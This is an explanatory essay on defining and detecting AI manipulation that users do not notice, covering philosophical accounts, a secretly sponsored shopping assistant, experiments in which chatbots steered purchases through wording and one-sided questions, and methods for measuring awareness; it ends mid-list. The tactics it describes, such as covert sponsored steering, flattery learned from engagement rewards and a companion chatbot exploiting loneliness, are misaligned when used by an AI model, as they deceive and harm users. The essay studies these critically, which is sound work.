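# AI manipulation below the user's awareness: how to define it and how to detect it

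## What it means to be influenced without being aware of it

AI manipulation below the user's awareness happens when an AI system influences people and they miss the influence itself, its purpose or its effect. The worry is older than AI. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Psychologists have also spent decades testing whether things people do not consciously notice can change what they do.

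The worry about hidden influence now extends to conversational AI. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what users type, can advise millions of people at once, in private, and tailor its words to each of them. Some of that advice might serve someone other than the person who asked for it. Whether this makes it manipulation depends on how the word is defined, and researchers disagree on the definition.

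### Ways of influencing a person

Suppose an AI fitness assistant is trying to get its user to exercise more. If it explains that exercise is good for the heart, it is using rational persuasion, which gives the user reasons and leaves her to weigh them. If it invents a medical finding, it is using deception, which is an attempt to make her believe something false. If it threatens to publish her private messages unless she goes for a run, it is using coercion, because it leaves her no acceptable alternative.

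These definitions follow Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study written mostly at Google DeepMind. One of their own examples, a fitness assistant, is harder to classify. Its developers trained it to keep people engaged, so it doesn't mention the risks of too much exercise and shows a message telling the user to keep working out so that she is "date ready". They count this as manipulation, which typically bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by misrepresenting information or playing on a bias or an insecurity.

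Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a mild form of influence, a small change in how options appear that alters what people choose without banning anything or changing the incentives much. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging, and so is a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, knowing that fewer would agree to it if they heard that 10% die. People disagree about whether the surgeon is also manipulating the patient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

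Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. A traveller with plenty of water who charges a dying man a fortune for a bottle exploits him, even though the buyer fully understands the purchase and is better off for it. Gabriel and colleagues also describe an online casino whose software identifies likely gambling addicts and offers them a free bet when their cursor moves towards the exit. The casino's offer is objectionable because it targets a weakness, even though the gambler can see the offer clearly.

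Manipulation, deception and coercion overlap. Some philosophers treat deception as a kind of manipulation, while others treat manipulation as a kind of deception. Coercion is the easiest of the three to separate, since people generally know when they are being threatened.

### Three things a person can fail to notice

"Unaware" is ambiguous, which causes a good deal of confusion. Chartrand (*The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, 2005) asked researchers to specify what consumers are supposedly unaware of, and offered three possibilities: the feature of the environment that triggers a mental process, the process itself, and its outcome.

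A person can be unaware of an AI's influence in three ways. She may not consciously perceive the thing that influences her (unawareness of the stimulus). She may perceive it but not know that it is meant to steer her, or for whose benefit (unawareness of the aim). Or she may not realise that it has changed her belief or choice (unawareness of the effect). Unawareness of one's own mental processes is less useful here, because people have little insight into those processes even when they read an honest product review. When someone has designed the influence, it matters more whether the target knows of the design.

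The standard example of an unperceived stimulus is a word flashed on a screen too briefly to see. *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing*, a social psychology textbook from W. W. Norton, describes laboratory work with words shown for a tenth of a second. Someone who doesn't see the word is usually also unaware of its purpose and its effect. But a volunteer who has been told to expect hidden words, and why, knows their purpose even without seeing them.

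The pattern is different with an unlabelled advertisement. Someone reads a warm magazine article about a hotel without knowing that the hotel paid for it. She has seen every word and may even know that the article made her want to go, but she doesn't know that this was its aim.

Now suppose a friend says openly that he would like her to move to his town, and spends an evening describing it. She hears everything and knows what he wants. She goes home convinced that she has discounted all of it, but if someone had asked her before and after how likely she was to move, her second answer would have been higher. She is unaware only of the effect. W. W. Norton gives a case from a shop, in which customers denied that the position of some stockings on display had swayed their choice. They could see the position but did not recognise it as a cause.

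Awareness also comes in degrees. Many readers half suspect that travel articles have sponsors. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people can know that something is influencing them without knowing how it affects them.

An advertiser intends an advertisement to influence people, but a chatbot may learn to flatter users because its training rewarded long conversations, without anyone specifically wanting flattery. A user can then be unaware of what the chatbot's behaviour promotes even though no one has hidden a plan from her.

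### The shopping assistant

Suppose a woman asks an AI shopping assistant for headphones to wear on long train journeys. It asks her a question or two, compares some models and recommends one. The maker of that model has paid the assistant's operator to have it recommended, and the assistant does not tell her.

Suppose a user asks an AI what to buy, not knowing that the maker of the recommended product pays for the recommendation. She is aware of the stimulus, since she reads every word of the recommendation. She is unaware of its aim, because she thinks the advice is solely for her benefit. She knows that the advice changed what she bought, but not that she might have bought something else without the payment. A notice saying "the maker of this product pays us to recommend it" would make her aware of the aim, but she might still not know how much the steering affected her choice.

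Most parts of this story already exist. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, cite Amazon's Rufus, which answers questions about products and suggests alternatives, and the shopping research feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT. They distinguish assistance, where the AI shortlists products and the shopper chooses, from delegation, where the AI picks a product and the shopper only approves it. Delegation would presumably make steering harder to notice, because the shopper may never look at the alternatives.

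The secret payment is invented. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the official documentation of the main AI products as of May 2026 and found that companies that sold advertising described it as labelled and generally kept it apart from the assistant's answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements do not influence the answers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes software that selects them separately from the system that writes replies. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that OpenAI has also tested "sponsored agents". A user clicks an advertisement and starts talking to an agent that a business sponsors, so she has at least a fair chance of knowing whose interests the agent serves. This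 evidence comes largely from what the companies publish about themselves, which outsiders have trouble checking without seeing a system's instructions and logs.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested secret persuasion by having 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of its users picked one, compared with 22.4% of people using a search engine that only listed sponsored books near the top.

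### How text on a screen moves people

A chatbot has only words and perhaps a few pictures to work with, but it can choose which facts to mention and how to frame them, as the surgeon does with survival rates. It can also put one option first, or sound enthusiastic about one product and lukewarm about another.

Some of these choices matter more than others. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, when a chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, against the 20% expected from random picking. Most of the steering came from the wording. Chatbots instructed to persuade wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others and praised it in superlatives. They added warnings about rival books or gave them only a flat description. Conversations with more of this faint praise for rivals were more likely to end in a sponsored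 choice, but the models chose their own tactics, so the experiment cannot show that the faint praise caused those choices.

An assistant can steer a user through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones that score the same on battery life. Pair B is far more comfortable, and pair A is far better on a third feature. Asking whether comfort or battery life matters more favors the maker of B. A shopper who cares mainly about the third feature can truthfully answer "comfort", and the system then recommends B, although by her own priorities A is worth 0.76 and B only about 0.53. Across 40 such cases, one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the sponsor but told the model to stay helpful, had no effect. Li's shoppers were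 simulated, so the study shows how this steering could happen but not how often it would work on real people.

Personalisation adds to these influences. An assistant can tie a product to wishes the user has just expressed and, if it remembers past conversations, to details from months of them, such as her budget, her taste and her worry about her hearing. Remembering these details improves the advice, but it also builds trust and helps the system identify what is most likely to persuade her. Gabriel and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate how much AI systems know, which gives any recommendation extra weight.

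None of these techniques is suspect in itself. Every answer has to leave facts out and put something first, so the presence of framing or selection proves little. What one wants to know is how the answer would have differed without the commercial motive, and Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in just this way:

influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it)

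Here P is probability, and both terms refer to the same user in the same situation. The figures for the persuading chatbot (61.2%) and the one that only placed sponsored books first (26.8%) give an estimate of such a difference, about 34 percentage points.

Chatbots hardly ever influence people subliminally in the psychologist's sense, which is by presenting something below the threshold of conscious perception. (Some legal texts use "subliminal" more broadly.) Text in a chat window stays there until the user has read it. Generated video or sound could in principle carry a hidden stimulus, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the power of subliminal advertising is almost certainly much exaggerated. So in chat, the unawareness that matters is nearly always unawareness of the influence's aim or effect.

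### How large an effect, and how trustworthy

Much of the evidence on hidden influence comes from experiments that compare two groups. To put the results on a common scale, researchers usually use the effect size d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average.

Suppose people rate how much they want a pair of headphones from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Those who talked to a neutral assistant average 50, and those who talked to a steering one average 54. The effect size, Cohen's d, is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small (0.5 is medium). If one shopper is picked at random from each group, the steered one will give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if steering had no effect. An effect this size is invisible in any single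 person, but over a million shoppers it could be worth a lot of money.

Small effects are hard to measure accurately, and publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, makes this worse. Suppose the true difference is only 2 points, a d of 0.1, and many teams look for it with 50 people in each group. With groups that small, results vary so much by chance that a difference must reach about 8 points to be statistically significant by the conventional test. If journals publish only significant results that favour the hypothesis, every published study reports an effect at least four times too large. Averaging those studies doesn't correct the error, because the average leaves out the unpublished results.

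The best remedy is a close replication, which follows the original method as exactly as possible, preferably with far more people and a promise to publish whatever the result. With 1,000 people in each group, nearly all such replications would give a result within 2 points of the true value. Looser replications, with new materials or a different task, help show how far an effect extends, but when one fails, defenders of the original can always blame the changes.

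### Unawareness or weakness as a test

The headphone buyer and the casino's gambler suggest two different tests for manipulation. The buyer does not know that someone is steering her, and on the hidden-influence account, her ignorance makes the influence manipulative. The gambler may know exactly what the casino is doing, but the casino exploits his addiction. Under a test based on vulnerability exploitation, an influence would be manipulative if it works through such a weakness.

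Neither unawareness nor an exploited weakness is obviously the right test for manipulation. People often notice when someone is guilt-tripping them, and most still call it manipulation. The headphone buyer has no particular weakness unless trusting a seemingly impartial adviser counts as one, in which case nearly everyone who asks for advice is vulnerable. A test also has to work on evidence that a researcher or a court can obtain, such as a transcript, an experiment or a user's own account of what she noticed. It is unclear whether either test can distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence on that evidence.

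## Definitions of manipulation: hidden influence, exploited weakness and their rivals

A definition of manipulation can be too broad, covering influence that nobody objects to, or too narrow, leaving out influence that almost everyone calls manipulative. Philosophers look for both faults by testing definitions against cases, which are varied enough to make defining manipulation difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that a man might use on a woman who won't do what he wants. He could nag her, sulk, play up her fears, exaggerate the merits of his plan or make her doubt her own judgement. Some of these tactics depend on stealth, while others are obvious.

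### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an especially influential version of the hidden-influence account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They argue that manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

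This definition includes exploited weaknesses, but it relies mainly on covertness to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Exploiting a weakness is often how the influence stays hidden. Susser and colleagues think that putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice, though it may still be justified. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, and they see nothing wrong with a doctor's advertisement on a health website. But they do consider the advertisement manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and it is shown to people whom the advertiser suspects of being depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

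The shopping assistant with a secret sponsor fits the definition fairly well. Its operator intends to steer the shopper and hides the sponsor's payment. The shopper's weakness is less obvious, but Susser and colleagues count common mental shortcuts as weaknesses, and taking an adviser's word is presumably one of them.

One objection to the hidden-influence account is that it covers too much. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people make many everyday decisions without conscious deliberation, and that most of these seem harmless. AI makes the problem worse, because users can't see why a language model produced one word rather than another, and its developers can't fully explain it either. If not knowing this were enough for manipulation, a chatbot would manipulate people by telling them the capital of France. Klenk asks what has to be hidden. It could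 be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If it is the last of these, any unlabelled AI text would count as manipulation.

Defenders can reply that the definition requires the influence to be intentional, and nobody made neural networks complicated to stop shoppers from understanding them. They can also point to the words "couldn't easily become aware", which exclude things a person has merely overlooked, such as the order of dishes on a menu. But those words don't exclude a model's inner workings, which the shopper couldn't discover by reflection. Defenders therefore have to specify which facts matter, and the most plausible answer is facts about whose purpose the influence serves. The shopper doesn't need to understand neural networks because she relies on a simple assumption, that the assistant is trying to find her good headphones, and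 the payment makes that assumption false.

The account needs a standard for "easily". Suppose the operator mentions payments on page 14 of its terms, or the assistant admits to them whenever someone asks. A suspicious shopper could find out in a minute, but few shoppers would think to check. It would be odd if the mere chance to find out made the steering innocent. A sensible version of the account would judge ease by what ordinary users actually find out.

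The opposite objection is that the account covers too little, because some manipulation is not hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing from his parents. Klenk takes a subtler case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. The smell may influence buyers even if they know exactly what it is for. He also cites the "roach motel", a dark pattern that makes a service exhausting to cancel. A customer on the sixth cancellation screen knows that the company is trying to stop them from leaving.

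Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases someone tried to conceal the tactic and failed. They argue that once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take that into account like any other fact. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. But the nagging teenager never tried to conceal anything. Parents who give in after two weeks may not have heard a good reason to buy the phone, and they had an acceptable alternative, which was to keep saying no.

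Other philosophers have tried to repair the account by requiring a hidden intention instead of a hidden influence. Radim Belohrad says manipulators always pretend to have intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield says they use methods that let them deny their aims. This change makes the account fit the example of the shopping assistant, but it still doesn't fit that of the teenager.

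Alan Strudler's more modest version doesn't try to cover every case of manipulation. He suggests that someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes her behaviour as intended *only because* she is unaware of it. Guilt trips may then be manipulative for some other reason. This version is probably the most useful for experimenters, who can tell half the shoppers about the payment and see whether they follow the recommendation less often. If they follow it just as often, the steering didn't depend on shoppers being unaware of the payment.

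Klenk also has a moral objection. If manipulation ends as soon as the victim notices it, the natural remedy is to train people to notice it, which puts the burden on them instead of on the manipulator. Susser and colleagues would not accept that remedy by itself. They argue that a bare notice doesn't neutralise manipulation, because people would also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why, and a notice explaining all of that is too long to absorb.

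They also believe that manipulation always harms a person's autonomy, her ability to decide for reasons she recognises as her own, even when it leaves her healthier or richer. Klenk and Hancock replied in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any claim that manipulation reduced a person's autonomy needs empirical evidence. If they are right, proving that an influence was hidden does not prove that it harmed autonomy.

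### Bypassed reason and induced mistakes

Other definitions focus on how manipulation affects the target's reasoning. Literally bypassing someone's reason means changing their behaviour without any input from deliberation, as hypnosis and subliminal advertising do in films. Hardly anything people call manipulation works that way. People who are nagged, flattered or frightened into something still deliberate, and so does the woman choosing headphones.

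A looser version counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, but this includes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking, neither of which is obviously manipulative. Klenk adds testimony as another example, since people usually accept what a credible source tells them without checking it. Many people use AI assistants the same way, even when the assistant has no sponsor. Counting emotions as reasons doesn't help much, because one then has to separate legitimate emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which was the original problem.

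Massimo Renzo's version is more promising. He thinks manipulators need their target's reasoning and turn it against her by intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. The sponsored assistant does rely on the shopper to reason well, because it gives her a one-sided set of facts and she draws a sensible conclusion from them. It remains unclear whether the reasons that count are the priorities she has now or the ones she would have if she knew more about headphones.

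Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has defended a trickery account since 1996. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The account therefore covers manipulation by true statements, which definitions based on lying miss. In Li's simulations of headphone buyers, for example, the assistant could draw attention away from the feature that mattered most by asking an accurate, relevant question about comfort. The account also covers guilt trips that everyone can see, as long as the guilt is excessive.

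Philosophers disagree about whose ideals to use. In Noggle's early version, the influencer must be trying to cause what he regards as a mistake, so a salesman who sincerely overrates his headphones isn't manipulating anyone. Others use an objective standard. Barnhill adds that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest. This would excuse a friend who talks a nervous speaker into slightly too much confidence. It wouldn't excuse the sponsored assistant, even when the sponsor's headphones happen to be the best buy, because the condition concerns what is typical and secretly paid advice tends to go against the buyer's interests.

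Nagging is harder for a trickery account to explain, because it need not create any false belief or unsuitable feeling. Noggle revised the theory in 2020, mainly to cover cases of pressure. In the revised version, the Mistake Account, manipulation works by inducing some kind of mistake. His 2025 statement of it holds that pressure induces people to act against their better judgement (akrasia). Parents worn out by nagging, for example, know that they shouldn't buy the phone but buy it anyway. That describes some cases well, but other parents may reasonably decide that peace and quiet is worth buying a phone for.

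Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's theory as influencer-centred because it depends so heavily on what the influencer intends. This makes the theory hard to apply to AI. Klenk, for example, describes companies that use automated A/B testing, in which software shows different designs to different visitors and adopts whichever gets the best results. The adopted version may be a dark pattern that no one at the company designed or wanted.

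One could conclude that such software doesn't manipulate, because it has no intentions, or that manipulation doesn't require intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia also sets out compromises, such as that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies with designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk developed the idea about care into a definition, first in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method was not chosen out of a wish to reveal reasons to the target. Klenk now prefers "indifferent" to "careless", because manipulators often plan with great care but choose whatever method works.

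The aim can be a system's function rather than anyone's conscious intention. A recommender system's "watch next" button, for example, has the function of keeping people watching. The definition therefore covers the A/B test as well as the cookies and the roach motel. It also covers the sponsored assistant, whose operator wants sales and doesn't care whether they come from good reasons or misplaced trust.

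The account risks counting nearly everything else as manipulation. A job candidate usually wears a suit to make an impression, and it is hard to describe this as revealing reasons to hire her. Klenk admits that generative AI might be manipulative by nature, which would leave no distinction between its legitimate and illegitimate uses. He also says that the account needs to explain more fully what it takes to reveal reasons to someone.

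Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system told the user with what it would have told her if its aim had been to reveal reasons to her. This is feasible for the shopping assistant because one could run the same conversation with and without the sponsor's instructions. The comparison resembles Qiu and Mei's formula for commercial influence, but it concerns messages rather than purchases.

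However, this comparison can miss an assistant's indifference to reasons. An assistant trained only to maximise sales might learn to give accurate product information because that sells best. Its answers would then match those of an honest adviser, so the comparison would not reveal that it was still indifferent to reasons. Users would have little cause to complain unless other kinds of answers began to sell better.

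Klenk doubts that text alone can show whether a statement is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Software that scans for manipulative wording would need a lot of information about the situation, and probably about why the speaker chose those words.

### Exploited weakness

In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The second half of his definition can be used as a test on its own, and it explains what is wrong with the casino's free bets. Tseng (2025), in *Making Vulnerability*, also sees a practical advantage in starting from vulnerability rather than autonomy, because the law already treats vulnerability as something that merits a response.

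It is hard to say what counts as a weakness. If shared biases count, anyone who makes a list or quotes a survival rate exploits one, since order and framing sway most people. Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing can't be manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. This reply is good but incomplete, because an honest assistant also puts its best recommendation first on purpose, so deliberateness can't be what distinguishes it from an assistant that puts a sponsored recommendation first.

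A definition that counts only members of certain groups as vulnerable, such as children or people with disabilities, would exclude a healthy man of 45 with a good job who has been lonely since his divorce. Every night he talks to a companion chatbot, and whenever he tries to leave, it tells him how much it will miss him, a message that works because he is lonely.

Susser and colleagues take a middle position. Besides biases that most people share, they recognise weaknesses specific to one person, such as a particular fear or a debt coming due. Rudinow thought manipulators could rarely exploit these, because people hide their weaknesses and few others know a person well enough to guess them. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance has removed this obstacle. They cite a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could work out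 when teenagers felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A chatbot may need to guess even less, because the lonely man has probably told it about the divorce.

Exploitation of a person's specific weakness is hard to use as a complete definition of manipulation, although it covers some of the worst cases. A reasonable test is whether the system would have sent the same message to someone without the weakness. The casino would not have, but neither would a bereavement counsellor, who approaches people because they are grieving and is trying to help them. To tell the two apart, the definition must also require either that the message persuades because of the weakness itself or that the result is bad for the person. The first requirement brings back the question of what it means to bypass reason, and the second is close to Barnhill's condition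 about self-interest.

### Doing without an exact definition

Perhaps no single definition will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cass Sunstein doubts in a 2025 book that the everyday concept of manipulation has a precise definition. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the forms governments should regulate. He applies the idea to AI, deepfakes and "sludge", his word for deliberate obstacles that discourage people from doing something.

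Sunstein had earlier called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not *sufficiently* engage a person's capacity for reflection. Deciding how much is sufficient is partly a judgement about values. An approximate legal definition leaves this judgement to legislators, who can ban the roach motel without settling whether it is hidden or whether its victims are weak. But such a definition may give little guidance on a practice nobody had in mind when writing it.

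Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, argued that manipulation comes in degrees. How closely a case resembles the clearest examples depends on features such as lack of transparency, use of the target's vulnerabilities, unwanted effects on her and departure from what people expect in the situation. The sponsored assistant has most of these features and the nagging teenager has fewer. Barnhill has suggested that, in practice, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. In the headphone case, the shopper would point to the secret payment.

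### Making the accounts usable for AI

Carroll and colleagues searched earlier definitions of manipulation for properties that one might measure in an AI system. They settled on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Their main concern was systems that learn to manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, for relevant facts about the world and for the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from a decision through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. For an assistant trained to maximise commission, the path would be:

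recommendation → what the shopper wants → purchase → commission

A diagram like this doesn't by itself show that a system is manipulative. Software that chooses maths exercises has the same sort of path because, as Carroll and colleagues note, it is useless unless it changes what students believe. A system also may not act on its incentives, since it may never learn the rewarded strategy in training.

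This is why they consider intent separately. In their sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about consciousness and doesn't excuse the designers. One formal version, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system performed the action, that it had alternatives, and that none of them was better by the system's own expectations and goals. This is hard to apply to a language model because researchers can't read its expectations and goals directly. A more practical approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If the shopper says that she dislikes the sponsor's brand and the assistant reliably finds a new way to recommend it, the recommendation is unlikely to be an accident.

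Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of *how* a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The simplest proxy is to ask people whether they noticed what the system was doing. They can be wrong, and the question itself may prompt a yes, because respondents tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests, though psychologists have developed more careful ways of asking. Another proxy is how well users understand the system, which researchers can estimate by having users predict its behaviour. Better understanding should leave less room for hidden influence, but Carroll and colleagues concede that it is difficult to achieve with complex systems and to pass on to the public. It also seems to be the wrong kind of understanding for the headphone case, because an engineer could know exactly how language models work and have no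 idea that a manufacturer was paying for the recommendation.

Harm has to be judged against a baseline, which can be hard to choose. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. For the shopper, the natural comparison is the same assistant without a sponsor. The right comparison is much less clear for someone who has read the same news feed for ten years. The alternative might be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and her opinions would have changed in that time anyway. Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing a baseline involves a judgement about which changes are acceptable.

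They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but find it hard to say in general what a person must be unaware of. It could be the system's decision procedure, its training or even its existence.

### Narrow and broad senses of "subliminal"

A draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited certain harmful uses of "subliminal techniques" without defining the term. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique* (2023), Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues tried to define it in a way that developers could apply. Huawei funded the work.

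Their narrow definition, which comes from psychology, covers techniques that use a stimulus strong enough to affect what a person does but too weak for her to report. In one experiment, a car's seat and seatbelt vibrated to inform drivers about energy use, and driving became more economical even among people who said they hadn't felt anything. The definition is hard to apply, since a vibration that a tired driver misses may be obvious to an alert one. It also leaves out nearly everything that worries critics of AI. For example, it excludes Uber's messages telling drivers who wanted to stop work that they were $6 short of a $40 earnings target, because the drivers could read them.

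The broad definition covers techniques that aim to influence people in ways that leave them likely to be unaware of at least one of these:

1. the attempt to influence them
2. how the influence works
3. its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs

The first and third clauses roughly match unawareness of the aim and the effect, respectively. The second adds unawareness of the mechanism, which makes the definition very broad, because people seldom know how any influence, even a well-written essay, works on them.

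Bermúdez and colleagues anticipated this complaint. They reply that many AI systems don't affect human decisions in the relevant way, and that a technique has to produce the unawareness predictably, so occasional confusion among users doesn't count. They add that the draft law would ban only techniques that materially distort behaviour in ways likely to cause harm. These replies narrow what the law would ban more than what the definition covers. Ordinary advice from a chatbot affects decisions, and its users are predictably unaware of how. The definition therefore relies on the word "distort" to separate honest advice from steering, and Bermúdez and colleagues interpret that word as significantly impairing people's ability to form authentic values and act on them.

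Bermúdez and colleagues turn this account into a procedure for developers. Developers first ask whether the system predictably influences decisions, then whether it tends to produce any of the three kinds of unawareness, and then whether it distorts behaviour. If it does, they assess the risk of harm, and if it doesn't, they keep monitoring in case that changes. The sponsored assistant would clearly meet the first two conditions, and arguably the third, since a shopper can't correct for a bias she doesn't know about. But Bermúdez and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop measures of whether an influence is subliminal under each clause. Until they do, developers who follow the procedure are relying largely on their own judgement.

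### What one would have to observe

The accounts of manipulation differ in whether they require a transcript, access to the person or evidence of the designer's purpose, and few investigators have all three.

| Account | What one must observe | In a transcript? | In the person? | In the designer's purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Intentional steering that she didn't know about and couldn't easily discover | Only whether the system disclosed it | Yes: what she knew | Yes: the intention |
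| Bypassed reason | Influence that worked around or against her reasoning | Rarely | Partly: how she decided | In some versions |
| Trickery | An attempt to cause a false belief, misplaced attention or an unsuitable emotion | Partly: falsehoods and slanted selection | Yes: the resulting mistake | Yes: the attempt |
| Indifference to reasons | A method chosen for its effect and not to reveal reasons | Only by comparison with a system that aims to inform | No | Yes: the aim or the training objective |
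| Exploited weakness | A weakness, and a message that uses it | Sometimes, if she mentions the weakness | Yes: the weakness | Usually: the targeting |
| Approximate legal definition | A practice that lawmakers chose to regulate | Depends on the practice | Depends on the practice | Depends on the practice |

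## How researchers test whether a person was unaware

To show that someone was influenced without knowing it, a researcher must measure both the influence and the person's awareness of it. Researchers usually measure the influence by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who weren't. Measuring awareness is much harder, because researchers can't observe it directly and are trying to prove that it was absent.

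### Forced choice and the objective threshold

Suppose a researcher flashes a word on a screen for a few milliseconds and wants to know whether people can see it. People differ in how sure they need to be before they say yes, so she gives them a forced choice instead of simply asking. On every trial, they must say whether a word appeared, guessing if necessary. If a person does no better than chance over many trials, the word is below that person's objective threshold.

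The usual score for this task is d-prime, written d′, which measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of trial apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often he says yes when there was a word, and the false-alarm rate is how often he says yes when there wasn't. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0. If the two rates are equal, d′ is 0 and he can't tell whether there was a word.

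Suppose Anna says she saw a word on 60% of the trials where one appeared and 40% of the trials where none did, while Ben says he saw one on 31% and 16%. Both have a d′ of about 0.5, which means they are about equally sensitive to the word. Ben is more cautious about saying yes, so he denies seeing the word on most of the trials where it appeared.

*On the other side of the mirror* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2014) states that a strict claim of unawareness requires a d′ of zero for every participant. Few studies meet this standard. A score near chance is also weak evidence of unawareness if the test had few trials. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations by 32 researchers, cites a reanalysis of 12 studies that used an average of 335 trials to measure the influence and only 82 to measure awareness.

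Forced-choice tests normally measure whether a person was aware of the stimulus, which is rarely in doubt for a paragraph in a chat window. But researchers could adapt these tests to measure awareness of the aim. They could show shoppers pairs of conversations, one with a sponsored assistant and one with a neutral assistant, and make them say which is which. If the shoppers can't tell, the steering is hidden in roughly the sense Susser and colleagues meant when they described influence that people couldn't easily discover.

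### Asking people what they experienced

The older method is to rely on what people report about their own awareness. In the 1880s Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow pressed two slightly different weights on a person's finger, asked which was heavier, and had him rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no preference for either answer. Even on the trials rated 0, the answers were right more often than they would have been by guessing.

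Most researchers in Stockart's group prefer a four-point scale that runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" to a clear image. If someone gives a stimulus the lowest rating on such a scale, it is below her subjective threshold.

A participant who gives a stimulus the lowest visibility rating but still guesses it correctly may have perceived it unconsciously, or may have had a faint impression that she didn't think worth reporting. Stockart and colleagues see no definitive way at present to decide between these explanations. One study, *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, favours the first. It found that stimuli people rated as invisible affected only their faster responses, while stimuli they rated as visible affected fast and slow responses alike. But Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, point out that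 the "invisible" stimuli may just have produced a weaker conscious signal.

Kiefer and Kammer (2024, *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*) found that subjective and objective measures agree in a substantial number of studies. Where the measures differ, Phillips (*Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*) thinks researchers will keep disagreeing however good their methods get, because they dispute what consciousness is.

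Researchers can use subjective reports to study all three kinds of unawareness. They can ask a shopper whether she saw a sentence, whether she knew its purpose, or whether it changed her mind. Her answer to the last question is the least trustworthy.

### Funnelled debriefing

Social psychologists usually question people once, at the end, with a funnelled debriefing. The questions start out general because specific ones give the game away. After a study of the shopping assistant, they might run:

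1. What do you think this study was about?
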